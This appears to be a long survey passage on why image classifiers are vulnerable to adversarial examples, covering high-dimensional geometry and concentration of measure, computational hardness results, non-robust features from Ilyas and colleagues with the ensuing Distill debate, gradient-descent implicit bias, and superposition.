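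More modest targets are easier to meet, but with σ = 0.1 a network still needs an error rate in noise below about 3 in 10 million to have no errors within 0.5, the common limit for CIFAR-10. Networks in 2019 were far from this rate, even when trained on noise. A network trained on CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images, while a network with standard training scored 95% on clean test images. In a network trained on noise of σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images had an error rate of at least 1 in 1,000 at that noise level, and the formula implies an error within 0.31 of each of those images. Better accuracy in noise also doesn't improve generalisation to every kind of image. Both noise training and adversarial training made networks less accurate on foggy and low-contrast images, and in the most severe contrast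 test adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%.

The theorem covers only noisy images, so a network can be an exception if its boundary curves around the clean image. Ford and colleagues found such an exception in the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. Adversarial training made that network robust to small perturbations, but it generalises worse to strong Gaussian noise than a network with standard training, reading 78.2% of digits correctly against 96.9%. It appears to have learned to round pixels to black or white, which works for images that are already nearly black and white.

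## The case that vulnerability follows from high dimension or computational limits

Some theorists argue that deep networks would remain vulnerable after almost any improvement in training. One argument, from geometry, is that when inputs have many dimensions, almost every input lies close to one that the network misclassifies. Another, from computational limits, is that a robust classifier may exist even though no practical procedure can find it. Both arguments rest on proofs, so the dispute is mostly about whether photographs satisfy the premises.

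### Concentration of measure

In a space with many dimensions, almost every point lies close to any set that is not negligibly small. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure, and the surface of a sphere is the simplest example. On a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, the squares of a point's d coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate of a random point has a size of about 1/√d. When d is large, all of its coordinates are therefore close to zero, and almost the whole surface lies near the equator, whichever point one picks as the pole.

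A hemisphere then comes close to nearly everything. On an ordinary globe of radius 1, the northern hemisphere and the strip within 0.1 of it cover 55% of the surface. For d dimensions, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, use a known lower bound on the share covered within a distance ε:

1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2)

With ε = 0.1, this gives at least 94.8% in 500 dimensions, and in 3,072 dimensions all but about one part in 7 million. The bound holds for a set of any shape, because no set that covers half the sphere expands more slowly than a hemisphere. If the set consists of the inputs that a classifier gets wrong, almost every input it gets right has an error nearby. Almost every point is also near a set that covers much less than half the sphere, though the distance is somewhat greater.

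### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied the link between dimension and vulnerability on a task they could describe exactly. Half the inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The network has to tell which sphere an input comes from. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones.

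They then attacked it with PGD, returning the point to its own sphere after every step so that the correct answer could not change. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The attack found no errors in the versions of the task with fewer than 100 dimensions.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that holds for every classifier. If a classifier gets a fraction p of the inner sphere right, with p at least one half but below 1, the average distance to its nearest error is at most of order

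Φ⁻¹(p)/√d

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse Gaussian function from the noise calculation. A classifier that must make some errors does best to gather them in a cap around one pole. In 500 dimensions, a cap that holds 1% of the surface begins only about 2.33/√500, or 0.10, from the equator, and nearly all points lie near the equator. With one error in 10 million, the distance rises only to about 0.23. As with errors in noise, a huge improvement in accuracy buys a small improvement in robustness.

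In networks of three designs, one with eight layers and 29 million parameters, errors were about as far from typical inputs as this limit allowed for the network's error rate, whenever that rate was high enough to measure.

But the spheres are easy to separate. As Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) point out in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, a classifier can classify inputs by their length. With a threshold of 1.15 it makes no errors, and no perturbation shorter than 0.15 changes its output. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives another robust classifier for the spheres, based on distances between data points.

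Gilmer and colleagues themselves trained a network that solved the task perfectly. It had a single layer of units that square their inputs, so it effectively compared a weighted sum of 500 squared coordinates with 1. Such a network is perfect if every weight lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. With an unlimited supply of new training points, all 500 weights ended up in this range. With only a million points, more than 300 fell outside it, yet the network made no mistakes on 20 million random inputs. The errors from these weights average out in a typical input, but an attacker can shift the input's length into the directions where they cause misclassification. Even when they started from a perfect network, 1,000 more training steps brought adversarial examples back while the average loss kept falling.

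The spheres therefore support the structural view less strongly than they first appear to. The limit applies only to classifiers that make some errors, and Gilmer and colleagues conclude that robustness on such data requires better generalisation, as the opposing camp also argues. The geometry adds an indication of how much better, since on the spheres an error rate below one in 10 million was not enough for robustness.

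The limit also does not carry over directly to images. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a region that holds 1% of the MNIST digits and is as far as possible from the rest, and found one at an average Euclidean distance of 6.59. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had an error rate of 1.4%, but attacks found its errors at an average distance of about 5.0. Robustness on MNIST can thus improve a great deal even when clean accuracy does not. Unlike points on a sphere, the digits vary mostly along a few directions, and errors placed far out along one of these are far from most digits.

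### Theorems for wider classes of data

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument from spheres to every concentrated distribution. To see why it holds, suppose that a classifier gets 1% of inputs wrong, and that any set containing at least half of the inputs comes within a distance b of more than 99% of them. Then at least half of the inputs must lie within b of an error. If fewer did, the inputs farther than b from every error would make up more than half of the total, so they would come within b of more than 99% of all inputs and therefore of at least one error, which is a contradiction. Since at least half of the inputs lie within b of an error, more than 99% lie within 2b of one.

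For many standard distributions, including those with independent entries, b is of order 1/√d relative to the size of a typical input. If an input has 3,072 independent entries and the classifier has an error rate of 1%, their inequality implies that an attacker can turn 99% of inputs into errors by replacing at most about 170 entries in each. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that for data of this kind an attacker can find such changes in a reasonable time. But the entries of a photograph are far from independent, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Mahloujifar and his co-authors left open whether images are concentrated.

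Shafahi and colleagues dealt with inputs whose values lie between 0 and 1, as pixel values do. They assume that each class has a density, meaning that its images are spread over a region with some volume, and they write U for the highest value that density reaches. If the images are spread evenly over all possible pixel values, U is 1. Take any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of all possible inputs. The probability that a random image from this class is misclassified or lies within a Euclidean distance ε of an input with a different label is then at least

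1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε)

With U = 1 and the usual limit of ε = 0.5, the bound is 93%. But images with U = 1 are random noise. If a class uses only half the range of each of its 3,072 values, U is at least 2³⁰⁷², and the bound is above zero only when ε exceeds about 18. That is a third of the distance between an all-black and an all-white image, and more than 30 times the usual limit. Real photographs are much more restricted than this.

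The bound is even weaker under the pixel-wise limit. The formula is the same, but ε is 8/255, which makes the result negative even for pure static. Shafahi and colleagues found sets that nearly attain the bound, so a better proof could not strengthen it much. A more exact version is informative when a class fills a very small share of the cube of possible inputs, as at least one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes must.

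They discuss several ways to avoid this result. If images lie on a surface with no volume, U is infinite and the theorem no longer implies vulnerability, although adding a little noise to every image gives the data some volume again. A classifier that may answer "don't know" can also avoid the result, but an attacker can then push images into that category.

Shafahi and colleagues also argue against blaming the number of pixels. Replacing every pixel of an MNIST digit with a block of b × b identical pixels gives the image b² times as many dimensions, but the perturbation needed to defeat every possible classifier grows by a factor of b, the same factor as the image's Euclidean length. Resolution alone therefore doesn't change how robust a classifier can be. Networks with standard training did become easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which they attribute to the training. They then compared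 digits enlarged to 3,136 dimensions with CIFAR-10, which has 3,072. CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attribute at least part of this to the greater variety of the photographs, which lowers U. They call the question in their title ill-posed because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and how distance is measured.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, avoid the problem of thin surfaces by making an assumption about where images come from. Each image is g(z), where z is a list of k independent Gaussian numbers and g is a smooth generator, which turns those numbers into pixels. Smoothness means that moving z by some distance moves the image by at most L times as much. If no class has more than half of the images, the share of images whose label changes within a distance η is at least

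1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²))

At η = 2L this is 83%. If L is 1 and we scale images so that a typical one has length √k, the perturbation is 20% of the image's length when k = 100 and 1% when k = 40,000. The theorem thus predicts small perturbations only if natural images vary smoothly in a very large number of independent ways.

Unlike the sphere theorem, this one covers classifiers that make no errors, because it counts any change of label, even a correct one. A perfect classifier changes its label only where the true class changes, so for such a classifier the theorem means that images of different classes lie close together. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if small perturbations do not fool people, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with very many dimensions.

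They also tested how tight the bound is, using a trained generator with k = 100. On CIFAR-10, the bound implies that for a quarter of images, a perturbation of at most 10% of the image's length will change the label. For a mid-grey image, this is about 2.8, more than five times the usual limit of 0.5. The corresponding figure for the networks they tested was much lower, at 0.02% with standard training and 0.2% with adversarial training, so even the adversarially trained network could in principle become 50 times as robust before reaching the bound.

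The same paper also shows that if two classifiers agree on nearly all images, most images have a single perturbation, of about the same size as before, that changes both answers. Under the paper's assumptions, adding a second accurate classifier therefore gives little protection. Another result favours defenders. If a classifier is robust to changes of size r as long as the generator could still produce the altered image, then replacing each input with the closest image the generator can produce, before classifying it, gives robustness to arbitrary changes of size r/2. Anyone who has an exact generator and can search it could therefore, in principle, avoid errors off the data manifold.

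*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) applies this kind of geometry to image networks with random weights, so it does not show how training affects them.

### Do photographs meet the conditions?

Natural images seem to have far fewer dimensions than pixels. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, from March 2026, estimates the dimension of single classes of natural images by two methods, counting the directions along which the images vary appreciably and measuring distances between nearest neighbours. For CIFAR-10 classes, the methods give about 10 and 20, in a space of 3,072 dimensions. For ImageNet classes, the estimate is again about 20, although each image has 150,528 values. The nearest-neighbour method underestimates the dimension unless the sample is enormous, so the true dimension may be higher.

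The difference matters because the geometric bounds shrink as the dimension of the data grows. For a classifier with 1% error, the sphere formula gives a distance of about 4% of the radius in 3,072 dimensions and about 52% in 20, so concentration in 20 dimensions cannot explain imperceptible perturbations. But low-dimensional data does not make a network safe, because the network still classifies every point in the larger space, including along directions in which natural images never vary.

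Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) measured concentration directly in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. They treated a classifier's errors as a region containing a given share of the images, and searched for the region with the fewest other images within an attacker's reach. If images were strongly concentrated, nearly all of them would be within reach of every such region. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they found a region with only 18.1% of images inside it or within reach. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) reduced this to 6.3% with a better search. Concentration therefore does not rule out an imperfect classifier with a robust accuracy of more than 93.7%, while the best defence of 2018 stayed below 50%. The 2021 paper concludes that concentration is not an important cause of the vulnerability of existing classifiers on the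 image sets it examined.

This is the most damaging evidence against the geometric argument, but it does not show that anyone can build such a classifier, because the hypothetical classifier gives the true label everywhere outside the chosen region and no training procedure has access to those labels. Real networks also tend to make errors on images that people find hard to label. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) considers only error regions made up of such images, and this lowered the estimated limit on robustness in every setting it tested.

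The remaining possibility is that the classes lie too close together. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked this on four datasets by measuring the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Usual attack limit | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
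|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

(For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, the figures leave out a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.)

If classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the class nearest to the input is perfectly accurate and robust to every change smaller than r. An image that moves by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from any other. In all four datasets that Yang and colleagues examined, r is larger than the usual attack limit. They infer that accuracy and robustness are compatible on such data, and that networks fall short of achieving both because of current training methods.

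Yang and colleagues' distance measure makes separation easy to achieve, since two CIFAR-10 images count as 0.212 apart if a single colour value differs by 54 of its 255 steps. More importantly, building their ideal classifier requires knowing every image in each class, not just a sample. They acknowledge that images from different classes could be closer together in the full distribution, although such pairs must be rare if none appeared in the test sets. Their result is good evidence that robust classification of these images is possible, but much weaker evidence about whether a network can learn to do it.

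*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that, for any number of training examples, there is a family of tasks on which every learning method has an average robust accuracy below 51%. Each task nevertheless has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, and a linear method reaches 100% clean accuracy on each. The tasks are easy without an attacker because the label can be read from a single entry of the input.

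### When a robust classifier exists but nobody can find it

The learner in the 2024 theorem has too little data, whereas Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn consider one with enough data but too little computing time. They argue that classifiers are vulnerable because finding a robust one takes too much computation. The other possible reasons they list are that no robust classifier exists, that finding one takes too much data, and that nobody has yet found the right algorithm.

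Their first result is that, if a robust classifier exists, finding one need not take many examples. Suppose we have a list of candidates, at least one of which is robust. We test each candidate on attacked training examples and keep the best. Each additional example makes it less likely that a bad candidate does well by luck, so the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. A list of 2ᵈ candidates takes on the order of d examples, but we have to test all 2ᵈ candidates, which for d = 3,072 means about 10⁹²⁵ tests.

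The result extends to data from neural-network generators, but it then requires a number of examples roughly proportional to the generator's weight count times its layer count. For a generator with a million weights, this is far more than the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The theorem therefore does not rule out that real datasets are too small.

Their main result is a task for which no shortcut exists, at least for a large class of algorithms. They build it in three steps:

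1. They start with Gaussian noise in d dimensions and secretly choose a small set of directions within that space.
2. Along each secret direction, the values of one class cluster around certain points, and those of the other class cluster around different points in between. They choose the points so that both classes have the same mean, the same variance and many more of the same statistics as ordinary noise.
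3. They add one more coordinate, which is 0 for the first class and a small number ρ for the second.

The clusters are well separated along the secret directions, so anyone who knows those directions can tell the classes apart robustly. To anyone else, every coordinate except the last looks like noise. A standard learner uses the last coordinate and gets perfect clean accuracy, but an attacker defeats it by changing that coordinate by ρ.

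The proof covers algorithms that learn from averages over the data, including gradient descent, the usual way to train networks. Such an algorithm can query the average of any function over the data, and each answer has a tiny error. Bubeck and colleagues prove that the number of queries needed for robustness to perturbations even slightly larger than ρ grows exponentially with a power of d. The proof does not cover methods that compare individual examples, such as nearest-neighbour search, but Bubeck and colleagues expect these to fail too.

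*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) removed this restriction by using a cryptographic construction. One class consists of random bit strings, and the other of strings from a generator whose output looks random to anyone who does not know the two prime factors of a certain large number. Someone who knows the factors can tell the classes apart even after changes comparable in size to the inputs themselves, but under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm of any kind can do better than chance without them. As before, adding a coordinate that reveals the label makes the task easy when there is no attacker.

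These tasks are artificial, because their designers hid every robust difference between the classes and then added a fragile clue that is easy to find. Photographs of cats and trucks, by contrast, differ in visible shapes. With adversarial training, Schmidt and colleagues reached a robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 far above the 10% that guessing would give, whereas efficient learners barely beat guessing on the constructed tasks. Natural images must therefore contain some robust patterns that gradient descent can find, though it may be unable to find others needed for full robustness. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn call a hardness proof for natural distributions the most important open question for their thesis, and a difficult one, because there is no agreed mathematical description of the distribution of natural images.

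The geometric theorems face the same obstacle, because nobody has proved that natural images behave like the data the theorems assume. They set real limits on robustness for points spread evenly on a sphere, for data with independent entries and for smooth generators with very many dimensions. Measurements on benchmark images, however, suggest that concentration leaves plenty of room for robust classifiers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an account of deep-learning theory, also treats the sphere bound as a warning that probably does not explain practical attacks by itself.

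## The case that vulnerability comes from what networks learn

The hardness proofs of Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn depend on an artificial clue, a faint signal that reveals the label and that a small perturbation can reverse. Other researchers argue that ordinary photographs are full of such clues. Because these clues help a network classify new images correctly, training that rewards only accuracy does not discourage their use. On this view, robust classifiers exist and may even be practical to find, but standard training favours non-robust ones.

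### Useful patterns that a perturbation can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made the best-known case for this view. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y of +1 and −1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst permitted perturbation δ:

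useful: E[y · f(x)] > 0

robustly useful: E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second. Standard training rewards a network for using any feature that passes the first.

To find out whether photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built new versions of the CIFAR-10 training set. For the "robust" version, they treated the outputs of an adversarially trained network's second-to-last layer as the features it uses. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps until its outputs at that layer nearly matched those for x. They gave the adjusted image the label of x. It has the features that the robust network relies on, while everything else in it comes from a random image unrelated to the label. They made a "non-robust" version in the same way from a network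 with standard training. They then used standard training to train new networks on each set and tested them on the original test images. The robust accuracies below are for Euclidean perturbations of length 0.25 and 0.5.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust, 0.25 (%) | Robust, 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
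| Standard, "robust" images | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Standard, "non-robust" images | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

The network in the third row never trained on an attacked image, yet it resisted many attacks that defeated the network in the first row. Longer attacks, with up to 2,500 steps, made little difference. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability depends on the data and that standard training alone does not cause it.

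The third network is still much less robust than the adversarially trained one, and the gap is wider under the usual pixel-wise bound. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. The adversarially trained network kept 61.6% accuracy, while the network trained on "robust" images kept 2.0%. They found that the network trained on "robust" images had gone back to using non-robust features. Filtering the training images therefore makes a network somewhat more robust, but nobody has shown that it can replace adversarial training.

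### Learning from images that look mislabelled

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images whose labels look wrong to a person. For each CIFAR-10 image they chose a target class, computed a perturbation of length at most 0.5 that made a standard network classify the image as that class, and labelled the perturbed image with it. They chose the target at random in one version and took the next class in a fixed order in the other, so that every cat was labelled "deer" and every deer "dog". They trained new networks on these images alone and tested them on ordinary photographs with their true labels.

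The networks reached 63.3% accuracy with random targets and 43.7% with fixed targets, compared with 10% for guessing. On Restricted ImageNet, which sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes such as dogs and birds, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

The version with fixed targets shows most clearly why this works. An image of a cat labelled "deer" contains two clues to its label, the visible shape of a cat and an almost invisible pattern that the first network associates with deer. If the new network learned from shapes, it would label real cats as deer and real deer as dogs, and would get nearly every test image wrong. Learning from the faint patterns would help only if real photographs of deer contain them too. The new network reached 43.7% accuracy on the test images, which means that they often do. If the perturbations had only exploited quirks of the first network, the new network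 would have learned nothing about real deer.

Ilyas and colleagues also scored this network against test labels shifted by one class, which are the answers it would give if it relied on shapes. It matched only 16.2% of them. The result reversed when they computed the perturbations against an adversarially trained network. A new network trained on the resulting images matched 5.8% of the true labels and 65.5% of the shifted ones. Those perturbations evidently contained few useful patterns, so the new network learned from shapes.

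### The exchange in Distill

Several researchers published comments on this work in the online journal *Distill*, some with new experiments. Engstrom and colleagues, the same six authors listed in a different order, replied to each comment.

Gabriel Goh pointed out a flaw in the version with random targets. A perturbation towards "deer" may make the visible shape slightly more like a deer. Since random labels are otherwise unrelated to shape, a network could learn from this slight resemblance. Goh found that it could account for a small part of the accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that this can happen and said it was a main reason for the version with fixed targets, in which the visible shape always points to a wrong answer.

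Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but not others trained in the same way. New networks trained on these perturbations learned nothing useful. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, such networks reached 11.3% accuracy with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones, about the level of guessing. Some adversarial perturbations are therefore just bugs, as Engstrom and colleagues accept. They say they never meant to blame the dataset alone, but maintain that fixing the bugs will leave the other adversarial examples in place.

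Eric Wallace showed that networks can also learn from unperturbed images with wrong labels, which suggests that the second network simply copies the first through its outputs. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they meant the second network copies features from the first. The effect appears even when the two networks have different architectures, so the second cannot be copying the first one's weights. Copied features also would not help on real photographs unless real photographs contained them.

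This reply seems logically correct to me, but it settles only whether useful non-robust features exist and whether networks use them.

 It leaves open how much of the vulnerability they cause.

### How many attacks use these features

Crawford and colleagues estimated this share by training four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights. A perturbation scores 1 if it changes the copies' average output as much as swapping in a real image of the other class would, and they infer that it altered features of the data. It scores near 0 if the average barely changes, and they count it as a bug of the attacked network. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks in which the perturbation scored below 0.1.

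| Perturbation size | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3 | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6 | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5 | 42.8 |
| 8/255 | 0.2 | 36.6 |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5 |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5 |

Bugs account for most successful attacks on the standard network when perturbations are very small, but for almost none at the usual limit of 8/255. The method may overstate the role of useful features, because copies trained on the same images can also share flaws caused by too little data. In the Gaussian problem of Schmidt and colleagues, for example, one pair of perturbations defeats every classifier trained on the same examples.

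Crawford and colleagues also tried sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. It cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average perturbation needed to alter the features stayed at 0.013 per pixel value, or about 3/255, whereas adversarial training raised it to 0.051, or about 13/255. As Engstrom and colleagues had predicted, a general improvement in training removed many of the bugs but did not make the fragile features more robust.

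Medical images contain such features too. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with random targets on five sets of small medical images. Networks trained only on the seemingly mislabelled images reached 59.24% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. Random targets allow the leak that Goh described, so part of this accuracy may come from visible features.

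The same study tested networks after adversarial training had removed most of their non-robust features. On the tissue slides, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary test images from 88.55% to 76.08%, but raised it from 24.89% to 45.78% on images with artificial corruptions such as blur and noise. On retinal scans, accuracy fell from 82.90% to 72.60% on ordinary images and rose from 27.72% to 60.90% on corrupted ones. Accuracy on corrupted images rose for four of the five datasets. Non-robust features can therefore improve ordinary generalisation while harming generalisation to shifted data. However, adversarial training made the CIFAR-10 networks of Ford and colleagues worse on fog and low contrast.

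Non-robust features may sometimes mislead a network even on ordinary photographs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared a standard ImageNet network with an adversarially trained one. Only the standard network was right on 10.0% of unaltered images, and only the adversarially trained one was right on 4.3%. When they removed fine detail from the images in this second group, the standard network classified up to 31.8% of them correctly. This evidence is weakened by the fact that the standard network had already got all of these images wrong, so any alteration could only raise its score. Cropping 2% from the edges took about a third of the images out of the group, but a similar number of others entered it.

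### When accuracy itself requires fragile features

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple task in which a classifier can reach very high accuracy only by using fragile features. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature, x₁, equals y 95% of the time. Each of d other features is drawn from a Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1, where η can be as small as 3/√d. With d = 3,072, that is about 0.054, so any one of these features is almost useless on its own.

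Their average, however, has mean ηy and standard deviation 1/√d. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so its sign gives the right label more than 99% of the time. But an attacker who can move every feature by 2η, or about 0.108, can turn each mean from ηy into −ηy, and the average is then wrong more than 99% of the time. The same attacker can hardly affect x₁, because its two possible values are 2 apart.

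No classifier can escape this problem by combining the features more cleverly. When the true label is +1, the attacker can make the weak features look exactly as they would for −1, while x₁ usually still equals +1. The same combination occurs without any attack in the 5% of −1 examples where x₁ is misleading. A classifier that treats both classes alike and has 99% clean accuracy can get at most a fifth of those examples wrong, so it must answer −1 to at least four fifths of inputs with this combination. Under attack, 95% of the +1 examples have it, and the classifier gets at most a fifth of them right. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 19%. In general, if x₁ is right with probability p, a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

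δ · p/(1 − p)

More data cannot change this, because the limit comes from the task. A classifier that uses only x₁ has 95% accuracy with or without an attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, for a standard type of linear classifier and η of at least 4/√d, adversarial training produces such a classifier, while standard training produces one with more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy.

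In experiments with linear classifiers of handwritten digits, standard training gave some weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave those pixels none. Standard training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, with some loss of accuracy.

Classifying real images may not require a choice between accuracy and robustness. Ilyas and colleagues describe a task for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, yet training with any standard loss function produces an accurate but fragile one. In that task, the classifier is vulnerable because training selects a fragile solution from among several accurate ones.

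### Robust networks that gradient descent does not find

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves that training can select a non-robust solution in two-layer networks. It studies gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once such a network classifies its training data correctly, its weights keep growing, but their proportions approach those of a solution to the maximum-margin problem. That problem is to find the smallest weights that still classify every training example by a fixed margin. This margin measures the network's output relative to the size of its weights, not an input's distance from the decision boundary, so a large margin need not make a network robust.

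Under the theorem's assumptions, every network that gradient flow can approach in this way is vulnerable to small perturbations. Other two-layer networks classify the same data correctly and withstand perturbations comparable in length to the inputs. The result holds for any starting weights, as long as training drives the loss to zero. For a given dataset, the same perturbation works against every network that training might produce.

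Frei, Vardi, Bartlett and Srebro extended this to new examples in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023). They prove that when the data form clusters whose centres are nearly at right angles to one another, gradient flow finds two-layer networks that generalise well but are highly vulnerable, even though robust networks exist.

*Feature Averaging* (2024) identifies a mechanism on similar data, which a linear example can illustrate. Take k cluster centres at right angles to one another, each of length √d, with half in each class. A classifier can separate the classes with a single set of weights, the sum of one class's centres minus the sum of the other's. An attacker can then change the classification by moving an input slightly away from every centre in its own class and slightly towards every centre in the other. The effects of these movements on the score add up, so the total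 perturbation needs a length of only about √(d/k). A classifier that picks the nearest centre withstands any perturbation shorter than about √(d/2). With 100 clusters, these lengths are 10% and 71% of the length of a typical input.

*Feature Averaging* proves that gradient descent tends to learn such averages when the labels give only the class. When the labels also identify the cluster, gradient descent learns the clusters separately and the network becomes robust. More detailed labels could therefore improve robustness where more examples labelled only by class would not. But these proofs concern small networks and well-separated clusters, and photographs don't divide nearly as cleanly.

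### More features than dimensions

Another proposed explanation for the vulnerability is how networks store features. A layer with n units can represent only n features in directions at right angles to one another. Networks often seem to represent more than n by letting the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. This works because most features are absent from any one image, so few of them interfere at the same time.

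If vᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1, and aᵢ is how strongly an image activates it, then reading off feature j gives

aⱼ + the sum over all other features i of aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ)

The second part is interference, which an attacker can build up by activating many features slightly. Suppose feature j overlaps with 100 others by 0.1 each. Activating one of them by 0.1 changes the reading by only 0.01, but activating all 100 by 0.1 each changes it by 1, as much as if feature j were fully present.

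*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that the vulnerability of small artificial networks closely followed the number of features they stored per dimension. It left open whether this explains adversarial examples in practice, since other theories explain them without superposition. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), Gorton and Lewis trained networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer, the networks stored more of them and became more vulnerable, except for a dip where features were arranged in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features stored per dimension.

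Nobody can yet control superposition in a real image network, so Gorton and Lewis used indirect evidence. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a network's internal activity from a few active features at a time, on ImageNet networks of varying robustness. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of more robust networks more accurately, which suggests that those networks have less superposition. In the last stage of the network, images attacked with PGD activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images. Both findings fit the theory, but robust networks might instead be easier to reconstruct because their activity is smoother. Gorton and Lewis say they cannot measure how much of the vulnerability comes from superposition.

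Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made a more precise prediction. In a linear network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer, the best perturbation for changing class j into class k is proportional to

Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

where W is the matrix of weights leading into the narrow layer, and wₖ and wⱼ are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. Perturbations found by PGD matched this prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and random directions scored about 0. However, the formula is also the gradient of the difference between the two scores, which a gradient attack follows in any linear network, with or without superposition. The match therefore confirms the geometry more than it confirms the cause. They also found the predicted structure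 in attacks on image networks, most of which had an added narrow layer. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, August 2026) connects this account with non-robust features. It proposes that adversarial training makes a network discard its non-robust features, so the network has fewer features to store and they overlap less. Elimadi tested this on artificial data with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, where the weak ones stood in for non-robust features. At every level of feature rarity tested, adversarial training discarded all 70 weak features and kept the 30 strong ones. Standard training kept all 100 when features were rarest.

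The design makes this outcome likely. Strong features had values of up to 6 and weak ones up to 0.2, while the attacker could change an input by 10% of its average length, or roughly 1. A single attack could therefore outweigh any weak feature. Elimadi's result shows that the proposed chain of causes can work, but no one has traced it in an image network.

### Regions that fill image space

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look at all the images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. To sample this region for the class "cat", they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is 90% confident that the image is a cat. They repeat this from many starting points and measure how the resulting images vary. If λ₁ to λ_D are the variances along D independent directions, the effective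 number of dimensions is

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

This measure equals D if the images vary equally in every direction and 1 if they vary in only one. For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, whereas natural images in a class have 10 to 20 dimensions. For a standard ImageNet network, it was over 130,000 out of 150,528.

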